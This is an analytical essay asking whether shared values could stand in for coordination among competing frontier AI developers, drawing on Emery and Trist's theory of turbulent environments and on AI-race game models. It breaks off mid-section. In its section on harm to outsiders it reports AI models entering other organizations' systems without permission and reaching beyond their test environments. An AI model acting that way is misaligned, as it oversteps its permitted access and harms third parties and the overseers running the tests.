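# Can shared values substitute for coordination among competing AI developers?

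## What is a turbulent environment, and why would shared values steady it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They compete, and a developer that holds a model back for more safety work may fall behind rivals that do not. The usual proposals for dealing with this involve coordination, meaning arrangements that tie each developer's conduct to the others', such as agreements, mutual checking and penalties. These are hard to negotiate and police, which raises the question of whether shared values could partly replace them.

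The idea that shared values might steady a turbulent environment has a source in organization theory. In *The Causal Texture of Organizational Environments* (1965), Fred Emery and Eric Trist argued that some environments change in ways that no single organization can adapt to alone, and that values held by every member could steady them. Their examples were canners and farmers. In their scheme, the values work through a loose association of members, alongside other measures, and do not replace organization.

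### Open systems and the canning company

Their starting point was the theory of open systems. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had described a living thing as a system that survives by taking in material from its surroundings, transforming it, and sending other material back out. Emery and Trist thought this description fitted organizations too, but that it left something out. It covers the traffic between an organization and its surroundings, and says nothing about what goes on within the surroundings themselves. They therefore distinguished four kinds of link, writing L for a lawful connection, 1 for the organization and 2 for its environment:

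- L₁₁ links parts of the organization to each other, for instance a factory to its sales department.
- L₁₂ runs outward, from the organization to its environment.
- L₂₁ runs inward, from the environment to the organization.
- L₂₂ links parts of the environment to each other. This is what they called the environment's causal texture.

The four kinds of link need not obey the same laws. For example, a javelin's flight through moving air belongs to a different set of causes from the thrower's aim and throw. Similarly, managers who understand their own company and customers very well may know little about L₂₂.

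A British canning company that Emery and Trist studied learned this at great expense. It held about 65 percent of the market for its main product, a canned vegetable, and that share had been fairly stable since before the Second World War. Expecting this to continue, the company persuaded its parent group's board to spend several million pounds on an automated factory. The factory could make little besides the traditional product, and its savings depended on long production runs.

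While the factory was going up, the last postwar controls on steel strip and tin ended. Cans became cheap, and some small firms began canning imported fruit to meet growing demand. Fruit is seasonal, so these firms wanted something else to can in winter. Other producers had started selling the company's vegetable quick-frozen. Freezing requires a very uniform crop, and growers in the United States, where the frozen trade was large, were left with big harvests that were unfit for freezing but suitable for canning. They had been selling these as animal feed. The small canners paid a little more and shipped them to Britain.

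Shoppers were also growing richer, and more of them bought the vegetable frozen or chose a different one. The new supermarket chains wanted cheap cans under their own names and placed bulk orders with the small canners, who had no marketing costs. Retailers' own varieties had previously made up less than 1 percent of the market, but within three years the small canners had taken more than half of it.

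The managers, whom Emery and Trist describe as able but traditional, first made an enormous effort to defend the old product. Then the board split over whether to supply the unbranded trade, and the parent group stepped in. The company recovered slowly, after many changes of management, with a very different range of products.

No competitor planned any of this. Steel controls, freezing technology, the fruit trade and supermarket retailing had little to do with one another until they joined up, and the managers had no particular reason to watch them together. (The researchers pieced the chain together afterwards, knowing how it ended, and a more watchful management might not have seen it in time either.)

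### Four types of environment

Emery and Trist arrived at four types of causal texture from this case and others, including studies of hospitals and prisons. These are ideal types, and most real organizations face a mixture of them. Emery and Trist left open whether there were more, and Babüroğlu later proposed a fifth in *The vortical environment* (1988).

In the simplest type of environment, the placid, randomized environment, good and bad things are scattered at random and do not change. The picture comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a creature wandering over a bare surface with a few heaps of food on it. What the creature finds in one place gives no clue to what lies in another, so it can only do its best where it is and learn by trial and error. Such tactics are enough here, although seeing farther helps. Emery (1967), in *The Next Thirty Years*, a longer treatment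 of the same ideas, quotes a calculation by Simon in which a one-third increase in the creature's range of vision cuts its risk of starving from one in ten thousand to one in 10⁴⁰.

In a placid, clustered environment, things still stay where they are, but they are grouped in regular ways, so one is a sign of another. Taking whatever is nearest can now lead an organization into trouble, and avoiding an immediate difficulty can lead it away from something valuable. The organization therefore needs a strategy, which means learning the environment, choosing a good position in it, and concentrating resources on getting there. Emery and Trist expected organizations in this setting to grow, become hierarchical, and centralize control.

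When several similar organizations share that setting, it becomes a disturbed-reactive environment, which an economist would recognize as an oligopoly. Each organization wants the same position as its rivals, knows that they know this, and expects them to get in its way. It needs what Emery and Trist, borrowing from German and Soviet military theory, called an operation, a campaign of moves that allows for the rivals' reactions and draws them off in a convenient direction. Organizations also aim for the capacity to move at will and meet challenges, rather than for a fixed share of the market, because, as Emery points out, a competitor may be giving up that share with little resistance while saving its strength for a better product. Stability is possible because the wider environment stays fairly stable, but it may depend on the competitors coming to terms and knowing, as Emery and Trist put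 it, "when not to fight to the death."

In the fourth type, the turbulent field, rivals still cause trouble for one another, but the environment itself also changes through processes that no identifiable rival started or controls. Emery's plainest examples are fishing and logging. Fleets that compete on the assumption that the sea will always hold the same amount of fish may together set off a collapse in the fish population. Once the collapse begins, it continues on its own and hurts boats that fished lightly along with those that fished heavily.

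Emery held that strategic planning and collusion could not stabilize a turbulent field, just as tactics could not stabilize the two earlier types of environment. His own fishing example fits poorly with so strong a claim. If the rival fleets knew that they were overfishing, they could stop it by agreeing on a quota that all of them kept. The claim is more convincing for trouble like the canning company's, where nobody could have said beforehand which firms should agree, or on what.

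### Where turbulence comes from

Emery and Trist attributed the spread of turbulence to three trends. One was that organizations had grown so large, in order to compete with others like them, that their ordinary conduct could start processes in the environment itself. They compared this to a company of soldiers marching in step over a bridge. The soldiers only mean to cross, but their combined steps make the bridge sway.

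Another was the deepening tie between the economy and the rest of society, which drew legislators and regulators further into what businesses did. It also gave small decisions far-reaching effects. Emery reports that when Dutch producers added a chemical to margarine to stop it spattering, they caused a major crisis in the national margarine market. The third was reliance on research and development to keep up with competitors, which kept the environment constantly changing. In 1967 Emery added a fourth, faster communication, which leaves so little time between an action and the reaction to it that the whole system may start to overcorrect.

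Turbulence greatly increases an organization's relevant uncertainty, meaning what it needs to know to act well but cannot foresee. The consequences of a decision may grow at any point instead of fading with distance, or they may die out where the organization was counting on them.

Emery was not sure of this list, and conceded that the trends might not be the significant part of the picture. His collaborator Merrelyn Emery (2026) reports in *Fifty Years On* that he later replaced it, tracing turbulence to the loss of two assumptions after the Second World War. Wartime productivity had destroyed the belief that there was not enough to go around, and the hydrogen bomb had destroyed the belief that people must subordinate themselves to the nation's need to wage war. People stopped accepting hierarchy when they lost these beliefs. The change affects how the theory can be applied, because the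 trends of 1965 can be present in one industry and absent in another, whereas the later explanation describes a whole era.

Emery and Trist saw the three trends working together in the case of the National Farmers Union of Great Britain. More than 200,000 of the 250,000 farmers in England and Wales belonged to it. The union had asked for help with communications, because headquarters felt out of touch with the county branches and the county branches with the local ones. The researchers concluded that the trouble lay outside the union. For two decades it had negotiated price supports with the government at annual reviews, and the government had agreed to them because war, or the threat of war, made home-grown food necessary. Nuclear stalemate was weakening that reason. Farmers now faced more competition from one another and from abroad. A few giant firms controlled the supply of fertilizer,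 machinery and seed, and a few others dominated the processing and distribution of food.

Emery and Trist thought the workable solution required most farmers to consent to some union control over what they grew, how they grew it, to what standard, and how they sold most of it. The farmers hated the idea. Although they depended on the union, they remained intensely individualistic, and progress was slow and full of conflict. They already shared a value, independence, but it hindered the solution instead of steadying their environment. The proposed remedy was coordination, which the farmers could accept only after their values changed.

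### The argument for values

Neither of the two cases, then, is an example of values calming a turbulent field. The argument that values could do so is a theoretical one. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. In a turbulent field, no organization can trace the consequences of its actions far enough to choose among them on that basis.
2. People in all societies have met lasting uncertainty of this kind with rules, such as the Ten Commandments, that give them a ready guide to what they may and may not do.
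3. An organization that accepts such a rule no longer has to work out what each of a large class of events means for it, because the rule supplies the answer.
4. If all the members of the field accept the same rule, the field itself becomes simpler and more nearly static, and organizations can adapt to it successfully again.

A fishing skipper cannot work out what catching one more ton of cod will do to the stock in ten years, but can tell at once whether they are following a rule against fishing on the spawning grounds. Emery notes that such answers are nearly binary. So far the argument concerns only how people make decisions, and it seems sound.

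The fourth step is the difficult one, because it moves from the skipper's decision to the environment itself. A rule may make decisions easier without making the environment any steadier, and Emery and Trist do not explain what connects the two. The step seems to hold only if the members' own actions cause the turbulence and the rule forbids those particular actions. If every boat stays off the spawning grounds, the stock has a chance to recover, and each skipper can also stop guessing what the other boats will do there. If the turbulence comes from somewhere else, a common rule makes the members' behavior more alike but does not reduce the turbulence.

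Emery had a second argument, which concerns reliability. A system can protect itself against error by adding special parts that control the others, or by making every part better at regulating itself. For human beings, he wrote, shared values are the most significant means of self-regulation. He took the total error of a system to be the square root of the sum of the squares of its parts' errors:

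E = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

If four parts each have an error of 2, the total is 4. Reducing each part's error by 1 lowers the total to 2, while using the same improvement to eliminate the errors in just two parts leaves a total of about 2.8. Emery prefers shared values to a strong controller because spreading the effort reduces the total more. But the comparison assumes that the parts start out about equally prone to error. If one part has an error of 10 and the other three have errors of 2 each, the same formula gives a total of about 10.6, and eliminating the errors in those three only lowers it to 10. One badly behaved member can therefore cancel most of what the others gain by behaving well.

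Emery also described three ways organizations may respond when no common values emerge. They may become indifferent to which demands they meet, as when a firm diversifies until the fate of any one product hardly matters. They may split into parts that pursue their own ends without regard to the whole, or they may stop taking one another's behavior into account. He regarded all three as defenses that make a confusing environment more bearable for the part that uses them but leave the larger system with less energy to adapt.

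### The limits that Emery and Trist set

The argument's first condition is that everyone must hold the value. Emery and Trist write of values with overriding significance "for all members of the field". In the fishing example, one boat that stays off the spawning grounds while the rest keep fishing there loses its catch and saves very few fish.

The shared value also has to suit the environment. Emery and Trist acknowledged that a common value could be regressive if it failed to represent what the new environment required. A fishing fleet united in the belief that the sea always provides for hard workers would find its decisions simple, but it would still run out of fish. Emery considered "What values?" the most difficult question his theory raised. He thought that picking a suitable value from those people already held was a makeshift and dangerous solution, because existing values might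 not reflect enough of the new realities.

New values, however, take a long time to form. Emery and Trist cite an estimate by the organizational psychologist Rensis Likert that new group values might need ten to fifteen years to spread through a single large corporation or government establishment. They put the minimum for a whole society at a generation, and asked whether that was fast enough. Two years later Emery answered that it was not. He hoped people could speed this up by redesigning the organizations they worked in, and so learn new values on the job.

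To carry shared values, organizations in a turbulent field need a form of association that Emery and Trist called an organizational matrix. It joins dissimilar organizations that tend to succeed or fail together and could not take over one another's roles. The matrix uses values to decide what and who belongs in the field, and its members can then work out some order among themselves without much formal hierarchy. Professional associations were the longest-established model. Emery and Trist thought most such bodies would probably get their authority from somewhere other than the state. They also expected people to mistake a matrix for a tool of the older kind of rivalry and seek monolithic power for it, which others would then resist.

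Emery gave the matrix two distinct parts. One is a conference in which members develop ground rules, with enough secrecy and protection to search for them together while keeping their autonomy. The other is a related but independent process that gives the rules authority in the wider society. He also foresaw further controls on how values spread through the member organizations. The theory therefore relies on a fair amount of formal organization as well as shared values, though readers might remember it as a case for values alone.

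Emery and Trist expected only partial success. They thought values and matrices would turn a turbulent field into something like a clustered or disturbed-reactive environment, and they said other measures would still be necessary. In a disturbed-reactive environment, stability may depend on agreements between competitors, so by their account rivals could still need such agreements after shared values had calmed the field.

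### Value, norm, commitment and coordination

These texts use the word "values" broadly, for the Ten Commandments, the standards of a profession and the independence of farmers. Judging whether values can replace coordination requires narrower terms, and the fishing fleet provides an example of each.

A shared value is a standard that each member of a field accepts as a reason to act, whether or not anyone enforces it. Fishing skippers share a value if each believes in leaving enough fish to breed and would stay off the spawning grounds even when nobody was watching. A norm is a pattern of conduct that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Skippers follow a norm if they throw back small fish because everyone in the harbor does and would think badly of anyone who didn't.

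A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. For example, a fishing company might announce that it will land no more than 500 tons this year. With coordination, the fishing companies would divide up a total catch, inspect one another's landings, and fine any company that took more than its share.

Norms, values and promises can exist without one another. Skippers who care nothing about fish may still follow a norm, then abandon it once they suspect one another of cheating. A value may outlast that suspicion, but a skipper who sincerely holds it can still fish the spawning grounds, reasoning that somebody else will if this boat does not. A promise may express a value or only a wish for good publicity, and it binds only the company that made it. The three can also work together. The organizational matrix combines common values, ground rules that the members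 negotiate, and a process that gives those rules authority, so in the narrower terms it is already partly a form of coordination.

### How far anyone tested the claim

Emery and Trist admitted in 1965 that researchers had done very little systematic work on how new systems of values become established, or on how to test whether they are effective. The audience had not reacted when they presented the paper in Washington in 1963, but it became one of the most cited in its field, with more than 7,000 citations by 2026. Merrelyn Emery reports that Fred Emery thought people cited it a lot and used it little. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Emery (1980) suspected that the label "turbulent environment" had attracted more attention than anything else in the paper. The number of citations is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked the part about values.

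Emery's own school revised the claim after gathering evidence on it. The evidence comes from Search Conferences, planning meetings the school has run since 1972, first in Australia and later in other countries. Participants pool what they see changing in the wider world, describe the future they would most like, and then plan how to reach it. Merrelyn Emery reports that people with very different and even conflicting values, including different religions, had no difficulty cooperating on plans for purposes they cared about. If so, shared values were not what made their cooperation possible.

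The school's new answer was ideals, and Fred Emery set out a theory of them in *Futures We are in* (1977). In this theory, an ideal is something people strive toward but never fully reach, such as perfect health, while a value such as fairness guides how they behave along the way. The theory names four ideals: homonomy (roughly, belonging with others, the opposite of selfishness), nurturance, humanity and beauty. Pursuing one single-mindedly means sacrificing the others, and wisdom is deciding what to sacrifice in a particular choice. Merrelyn Emery describes the move to ideals as a correction of the 1965 statement about values.

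It is uncertain how far the correction can be relied on. The school devised the conferences, ran them and interpreted the results, and Merrelyn Emery gives no comparison with groups that planned differently. The participants had also come together to work on a common task, which is much easier than cooperating with a competitor.

Even at face value, the finding gives little support for using values in place of coordination. The participants cooperated without common values by meeting and making joint plans, which is much closer to coordination. In the theory of ideals, moreover, only individuals can seek ideals, they can do so only for a time, and ideals emerge only in groups whose members have equal status. A company could not seek an ideal on this view, though some of the people working in it could. Trist seems to have put the emphasis on working together. In a later paper on reforms of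 working life, he wrote that now that turbulent fields were becoming the main environment, "a greater emphasis on collaboration is mandatory".

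## Is frontier AI development turbulent, or only competitive?

Emery and Trist thought that rivals could stabilize a disturbed-reactive environment by coming to terms with each other, but that a turbulent field required cooperation between unlike organizations. The relevance of their argument about values therefore depends on which kind of environment AI development resembles.

If AI development is only competitive, the heads of perhaps half a dozen companies could in principle agree among themselves on how to proceed. If it is turbulent, their agreement would leave out many other people whose decisions matter, such as chipmakers, lenders, governments, and the staff who keep a hospital's computers secure. A shared value could then steady the field only if everyone involved held it.

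One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the leading developers could end a given problem by all changing their conduct. If they could, rivalry is the cause, and the disturbed-reactive type describes the problem well enough. If the problem would continue even after they all changed, as a fish stock can keep collapsing after the boats return to harbor, the field is turbulent in that respect. Emery and Trist do not offer this test, but it follows from their description of turbulence as movement in the ground itself. The answer can change over time, since a fleet that could have prevented a collapse by agreement may later be unable to stop it.

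### Spending on data centers

The first of Emery and Trist's three trends was the growth of organizations large enough to set off changes in the environment itself. AI spending is on that scale. In July 2026, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the total so far at over $1 trillion, with another $745 billion expected in 2026 alone. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

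The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) divides the same count into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure of a year earlier. Meta's exceed $800 billion, almost half of it for data center leases that have not started, with payments spread over up to 30 years. The totals include some commitments that have little to do with AI, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon. The companies also report their commitments in different ways, so comparisons between them are rough.

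The length of the contracts matters more than the size of the field in judging whether it is turbulent, since an oligopoly can be enormous and still be only competitive. A company that signs a 30-year lease has to pay for it even if its managers later decide that AI should advance more slowly, so the lease gives them a lasting reason not to slow down.

The contracts also tie the companies' finances to those of other firms. Oracle was the first large technology company whose spending on AI data centers pushed its free cash flow below zero, and it expects to return to positive cash flow by 2028. Until then, it plans to have suppliers finance some of the work and customers pay in advance. Free cash flow has also turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. If one big customer cut back, the damage could reach suppliers and lenders that had no say in the decision, and through them the customer's rivals.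 Investors could set off the same process by losing confidence, whatever the developers did. This is the closest parallel in AI to Emery and Trist's soldiers marching over a bridge. It describes how turbulence might start, but turbulence has not obviously started yet.

### Government and work

The second trend was the deepening tie between business and the rest of society. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Nvidia mainly supplies chips to the others, so the signatories were not all rivals for the same position.

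Emery and Trist were thinking of companies caught up in legislation and public regulation, and the accord is a weak example of that. It creates no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. But the accord also says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. A president can change what he or she asks of AI developers from one year to the next. The developers can lobby over such decisions but do not make them, and a change would affect all of them at once.

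The labor market is harder to interpret. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The researchers attribute the gap to people employers never hired, and name AI as a possible cause. Such a shortfall can have many causes, so this is weak evidence about AI. If AI is responsible, however, the effect comes from many employers each deciding not to fill a post, and no developer could reverse it.

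### The speed of research

The third trend was the constant change that comes from competing through research. The most discussed recent evidence on the pace of AI research concerns pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Researchers take a text that the model has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. They then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

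L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. The result is also called log-perplexity.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's own loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Two days later, the evaluation organization METR released *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted a line with one bend to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year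 before the bend and about 17 percent a year after it.

The factor of seven could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to a summary of METR's work by the Swedish site Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two broader indexes of model capabilities, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR itself, show no bend at the same point. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's test sample was small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

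Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for doing tasks well. Mowshowitz likewise finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. Models improved a great deal in those years while loss hardly changed. The constant change that Emery and Trist described was therefore present well before February 2026, and the case for their third trend does not depend on the sevenfold figure.

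Whether fast research makes the field turbulent depends partly on why the loss started to fall faster. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years' worth of research all at once. If so, the faster fall mostly reflects one company's recovery. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Techkoll reports METR's suggestion that the change is clearer for OpenAI partly because its loss had been so flat beforehand.

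The alternative is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that a METR assessment of Anthropic from earlier in November, taken at face value, shows a much larger speedup than he had expected. He describes a loop in which more capable models supply more research labor, which adds to the total research effort and so produces more capable models. It is unsettled whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating if computing power stays the same.

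A loop of this kind resembles the collapsing fish stock, except that the research runs on computers that a company owns or rents and can switch off. A company can't switch off its rivals' computers, but as long as each developer can switch off its own, the developers jointly set the pace of research and could jointly slow it. That makes the pace a feature of rivalry. It would become turbulence in the full sense if developers lost control of the systems doing the research.

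Fast research does add to relevant uncertainty in the meantime. The tests that developers and governments rely on are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Harm to people outside the industry

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, as Mascellino recounts. In an assessment that September, Anthropic explained that its models had been told everything was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The organizations whose systems they entered had taken no part in the tests.

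An effect on bystanders is not enough to show turbulence. A factory that poisons a river also harms people who never dealt with it, and the remedy is for the factory to stop. Each developer could likewise prevent such incidents by running its own tests more carefully. Emery and Trist label these effects L₁₂, meaning that they run from an organization to its environment. But the consequences went beyond the incidents themselves. Under the accord that the companies signed with the president at the end of September, they should make sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, so mistakes in a few companies' test setups had helped to shape the accord within a couple of months.

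That autumn's AI-assisted attacks are a better example of turbulence. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the reports do not establish how many.

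Developers are only one of the groups involved here. They or their competitors built the models, other people resold access, criminals chose the targets, and the victims were often running systems with known weaknesses. Most of these connections are L₂₂ links, between parts of the environment that have little to do with any particular developer. If every leading company stopped releasing models, attackers would still have the open models they had already downloaded.

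The British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Emery and Trist's remedy looks promising here. With a common rule, such as fixing known flaws promptly, very different organizations would know what to do without having to predict who will attack them or with which model. Following the rule would also remove some of the trouble itself, as the fishing fleet does by staying off the spawning grounds.

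### The case for calling it an oligopoly

A skeptic could reply that most of this turbulence begins with a handful of well-known companies. Six executives could all sign a single page, and five companies account for more than $3 trillion in commitments. If gw is right, even the sharpest change in the loss data traces to one firm and roughly one month. Lenders, governments and attackers all respond to what these companies build. On this view, talk of turbulence makes a concentrated industry sound harder to govern than it is, and it may let the companies present their own choices as events outside their control.

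The way the loss figures became public supports the skeptic. Pachocki wrote that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Twelve days later, his counterpart at Anthropic responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Rivals that watch each other this closely and calculate what each disclosure reveals are behaving as Emery and Trist said organizations in a disturbed-reactive environment would. They were also exploring terms for cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field could agree on common limits, and Kaplan wanted to work together on shared measures.

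The obstacles they identified also occur in oligopolies. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Airlines that agreed on fares might similarly start competing on meals and legroom. The solution is a more complete agreement, which doesn't require shared values that extend to chipmakers or hospitals.

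Merrelyn Emery would reject the skeptic's diagnosis, because she holds that the whole world has been turbulent since about 1953. On her account, AI development would count as turbulent however few companies ran it. She writes that people, especially in the corporate world, still often mistake today's environment for the disturbed-reactive type. She also suspects, from what Search Conference participants have said since the mid-1980s, that the uncertainty has become less intense. The 1965 version of the theory is more useful here because it allows an organization to face a mixture of types in different proportions.

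The skeptic is right that developers started much of the trouble but goes too far in assuming that they can end it. They can decide not to train the next model, but they cannot recall an open model from everyone who has copied it, cancel a landlord's 30-year lease by agreeing with a rival, or tell a government what to regulate. The oligopoly may also be wider than the accord suggests, since all six signatories are American companies and China has capable developers too.

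### Has the field gone beyond turbulence?

Two later proposals for a fifth type describe environments that are worse than turbulent. In the earlier one, *Hyperturbulence and the Emergence of Type 5 Environments* (1984), Joseph McCann and John Selsky argued that the demands on the members of a field can exceed their combined capacity to adapt. Members that still have resources then form protected enclaves, and the rest fall into "social vortices", where conditions keep getting worse.

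AI could develop in this direction, with large companies' good security teams fending off automated attacks while small firms and local hospitals take most of the damage. But hyperturbulence requires that the capacity to cope has run out, and the British agency's finding suggests it has not. If ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the attacks, the capacity exists and many organizations have not used it.

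Babüroğlu's *The vortical environment* starts with the ways people respond badly to turbulence. When stalemate, polarization and dogmatic attachment to a single theme become common, the links between parts of the environment freeze, and turbulence becomes uneven. Merrelyn Emery says Babüroğlu drew the idea from Turkey's troubles. She describes the vortical environment as so complex that people can only play dead, and regards it as a theoretical limit that real environments may approach but never reach.

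Frontier AI development in late 2026 is far from frozen. Models change every few months, and the two chief scientists exchanged data and proposals within two weeks. Regulation could still deadlock, since Trump has resisted calls for new safety rules. A long deadlock alongside very fast research would fit Babüroğlu's phrase "unevenly turbulent" fairly well. But the accord is only two months old and its text leaves room for legislation, so it is too early to call this a stalemate.

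### Which features fit which type

Neither fifth type describes the present situation better than the original four. Among those, the best match varies with the feature:

| Feature of AI development | Who could stop or limit it | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Racing to train more capable models | The leading developers, acting together | Disturbed-reactive |
| Test models entering outside systems | Each developer, by running safer tests | Neither; a failure within one company |
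| Long-term spending commitments | Developers for new contracts; lenders, landlords and suppliers also have a say over old ones | Disturbed-reactive, with a risk of turbulence |
| Shifts in government policy | Governments | Turbulent |
| AI-assisted attacks | No single group, though potential victims can prevent many | Turbulent |
| Fewer white-collar hires | No single group | Turbulent, if AI is the cause |

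Frontier AI development is therefore mainly an oligopoly, and it contributes to turbulence in the society around it. Developers who want to slow the race need to reach agreements with one another, which is the approach Emery and Trist themselves describe for competitors. The case for values shared across unlike organizations is stronger where the effects of development have already spread, as with the attacks. An agreement among developers would reduce new problems there, but it could not deal with the models, contracts and habits that other people already have.

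## When could a shared value do the work of an agreement?

An agreement between rivals works by changing what each has reason to do. It may penalize cutting corners or make each side more confident that the others will hold back. A shared value could replace the agreement if it changed those reasons as much. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can give a rough estimate of how strong the value would have to be.

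### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

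Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A company that gets on well with its rivals can still have a high e if losing the race would ruin it.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. They solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2, meaning that gaps in capability can be up to twice as large as anything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

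| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.1 | Five teams, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 10% | 3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 5% | 12% |

Throughout the model, less enmity means less danger. Danger usually rises with the number of teams, but it can fall when teams know only their own capability, as in the drop from 10 to 3 percent. Such teams take risks only if they are weak, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

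Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anything about any team's capability, including its own. Letting teams see one another's capabilities, rather than only their own, makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high but can make it safer when enmity is low. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarizes later work that is more favorable to openness, finding that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. On either account, the loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 could help or harm, depending on how much each company minds losing to the other.

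All of this concerns what developers know about their rivals' capabilities. The model leaves out whether they know how careful those rivals are.

### Two labs and a 10 percent risk

A much simpler race, meant only as an illustration, shows how enmity affects two rivals. Suppose two equally capable labs can each either take full care or cut corners. Cutting corners always beats a careful rival but leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster, which is worth 0 to both labs. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. As before, each lab values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 1 − e.

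If both labs are careful, each wins half the time and can expect 1 − e/2. A lab that cuts corners alone can expect 0.9. Care can therefore hold only if 1 − e/2 is at least 0.9, which means that e can be at most 0.2. The table shows what a lab can expect on either side of that limit:

| What the labs do | e = 0.3 | e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| This lab alone cuts corners | 0.90 | 0.90 |
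| Both cut corners | 0.765 | 0.855 |
| This lab alone takes care | 0.63 | 0.81 |

At e = 0.3 the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival is careful, a lab gets 0.90 by cutting corners and 0.85 by being careful. If its rival cuts corners, the lab gets 0.765 by doing the same and 0.63 by being careful. Each lab therefore cuts corners whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 0.765 when they could have had 0.85. Trust doesn't help, because a lab would cut corners even if it were certain its rival would be careful.

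At e = 0.1 they have an assurance problem, which game theorists also call a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Care is now the best reply to care, but cutting corners is still the best reply to cutting corners. If p is the probability that the other lab takes care, care pays when

0.95p + 0.81(1 − p) ≥ 0.90p + 0.855(1 − p),

which works out to p of at least 0.47. Two labs that each think the other 60 percent likely to be careful will both be careful, without any agreement. If each puts the chance at 40 percent, both will cut corners, although their values are exactly the same.

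The labs need less trust when there is less enmity. The required probability falls from 73 percent at e = 0.15 to 23 percent at e = 0.05. At e = 0, a careful lab never does worse than a careless one, whatever its rival does. In this example, the labs would not need an agreement if they shared a value strong enough to make them indifferent about who wins.

### How dangerous the labs think it is

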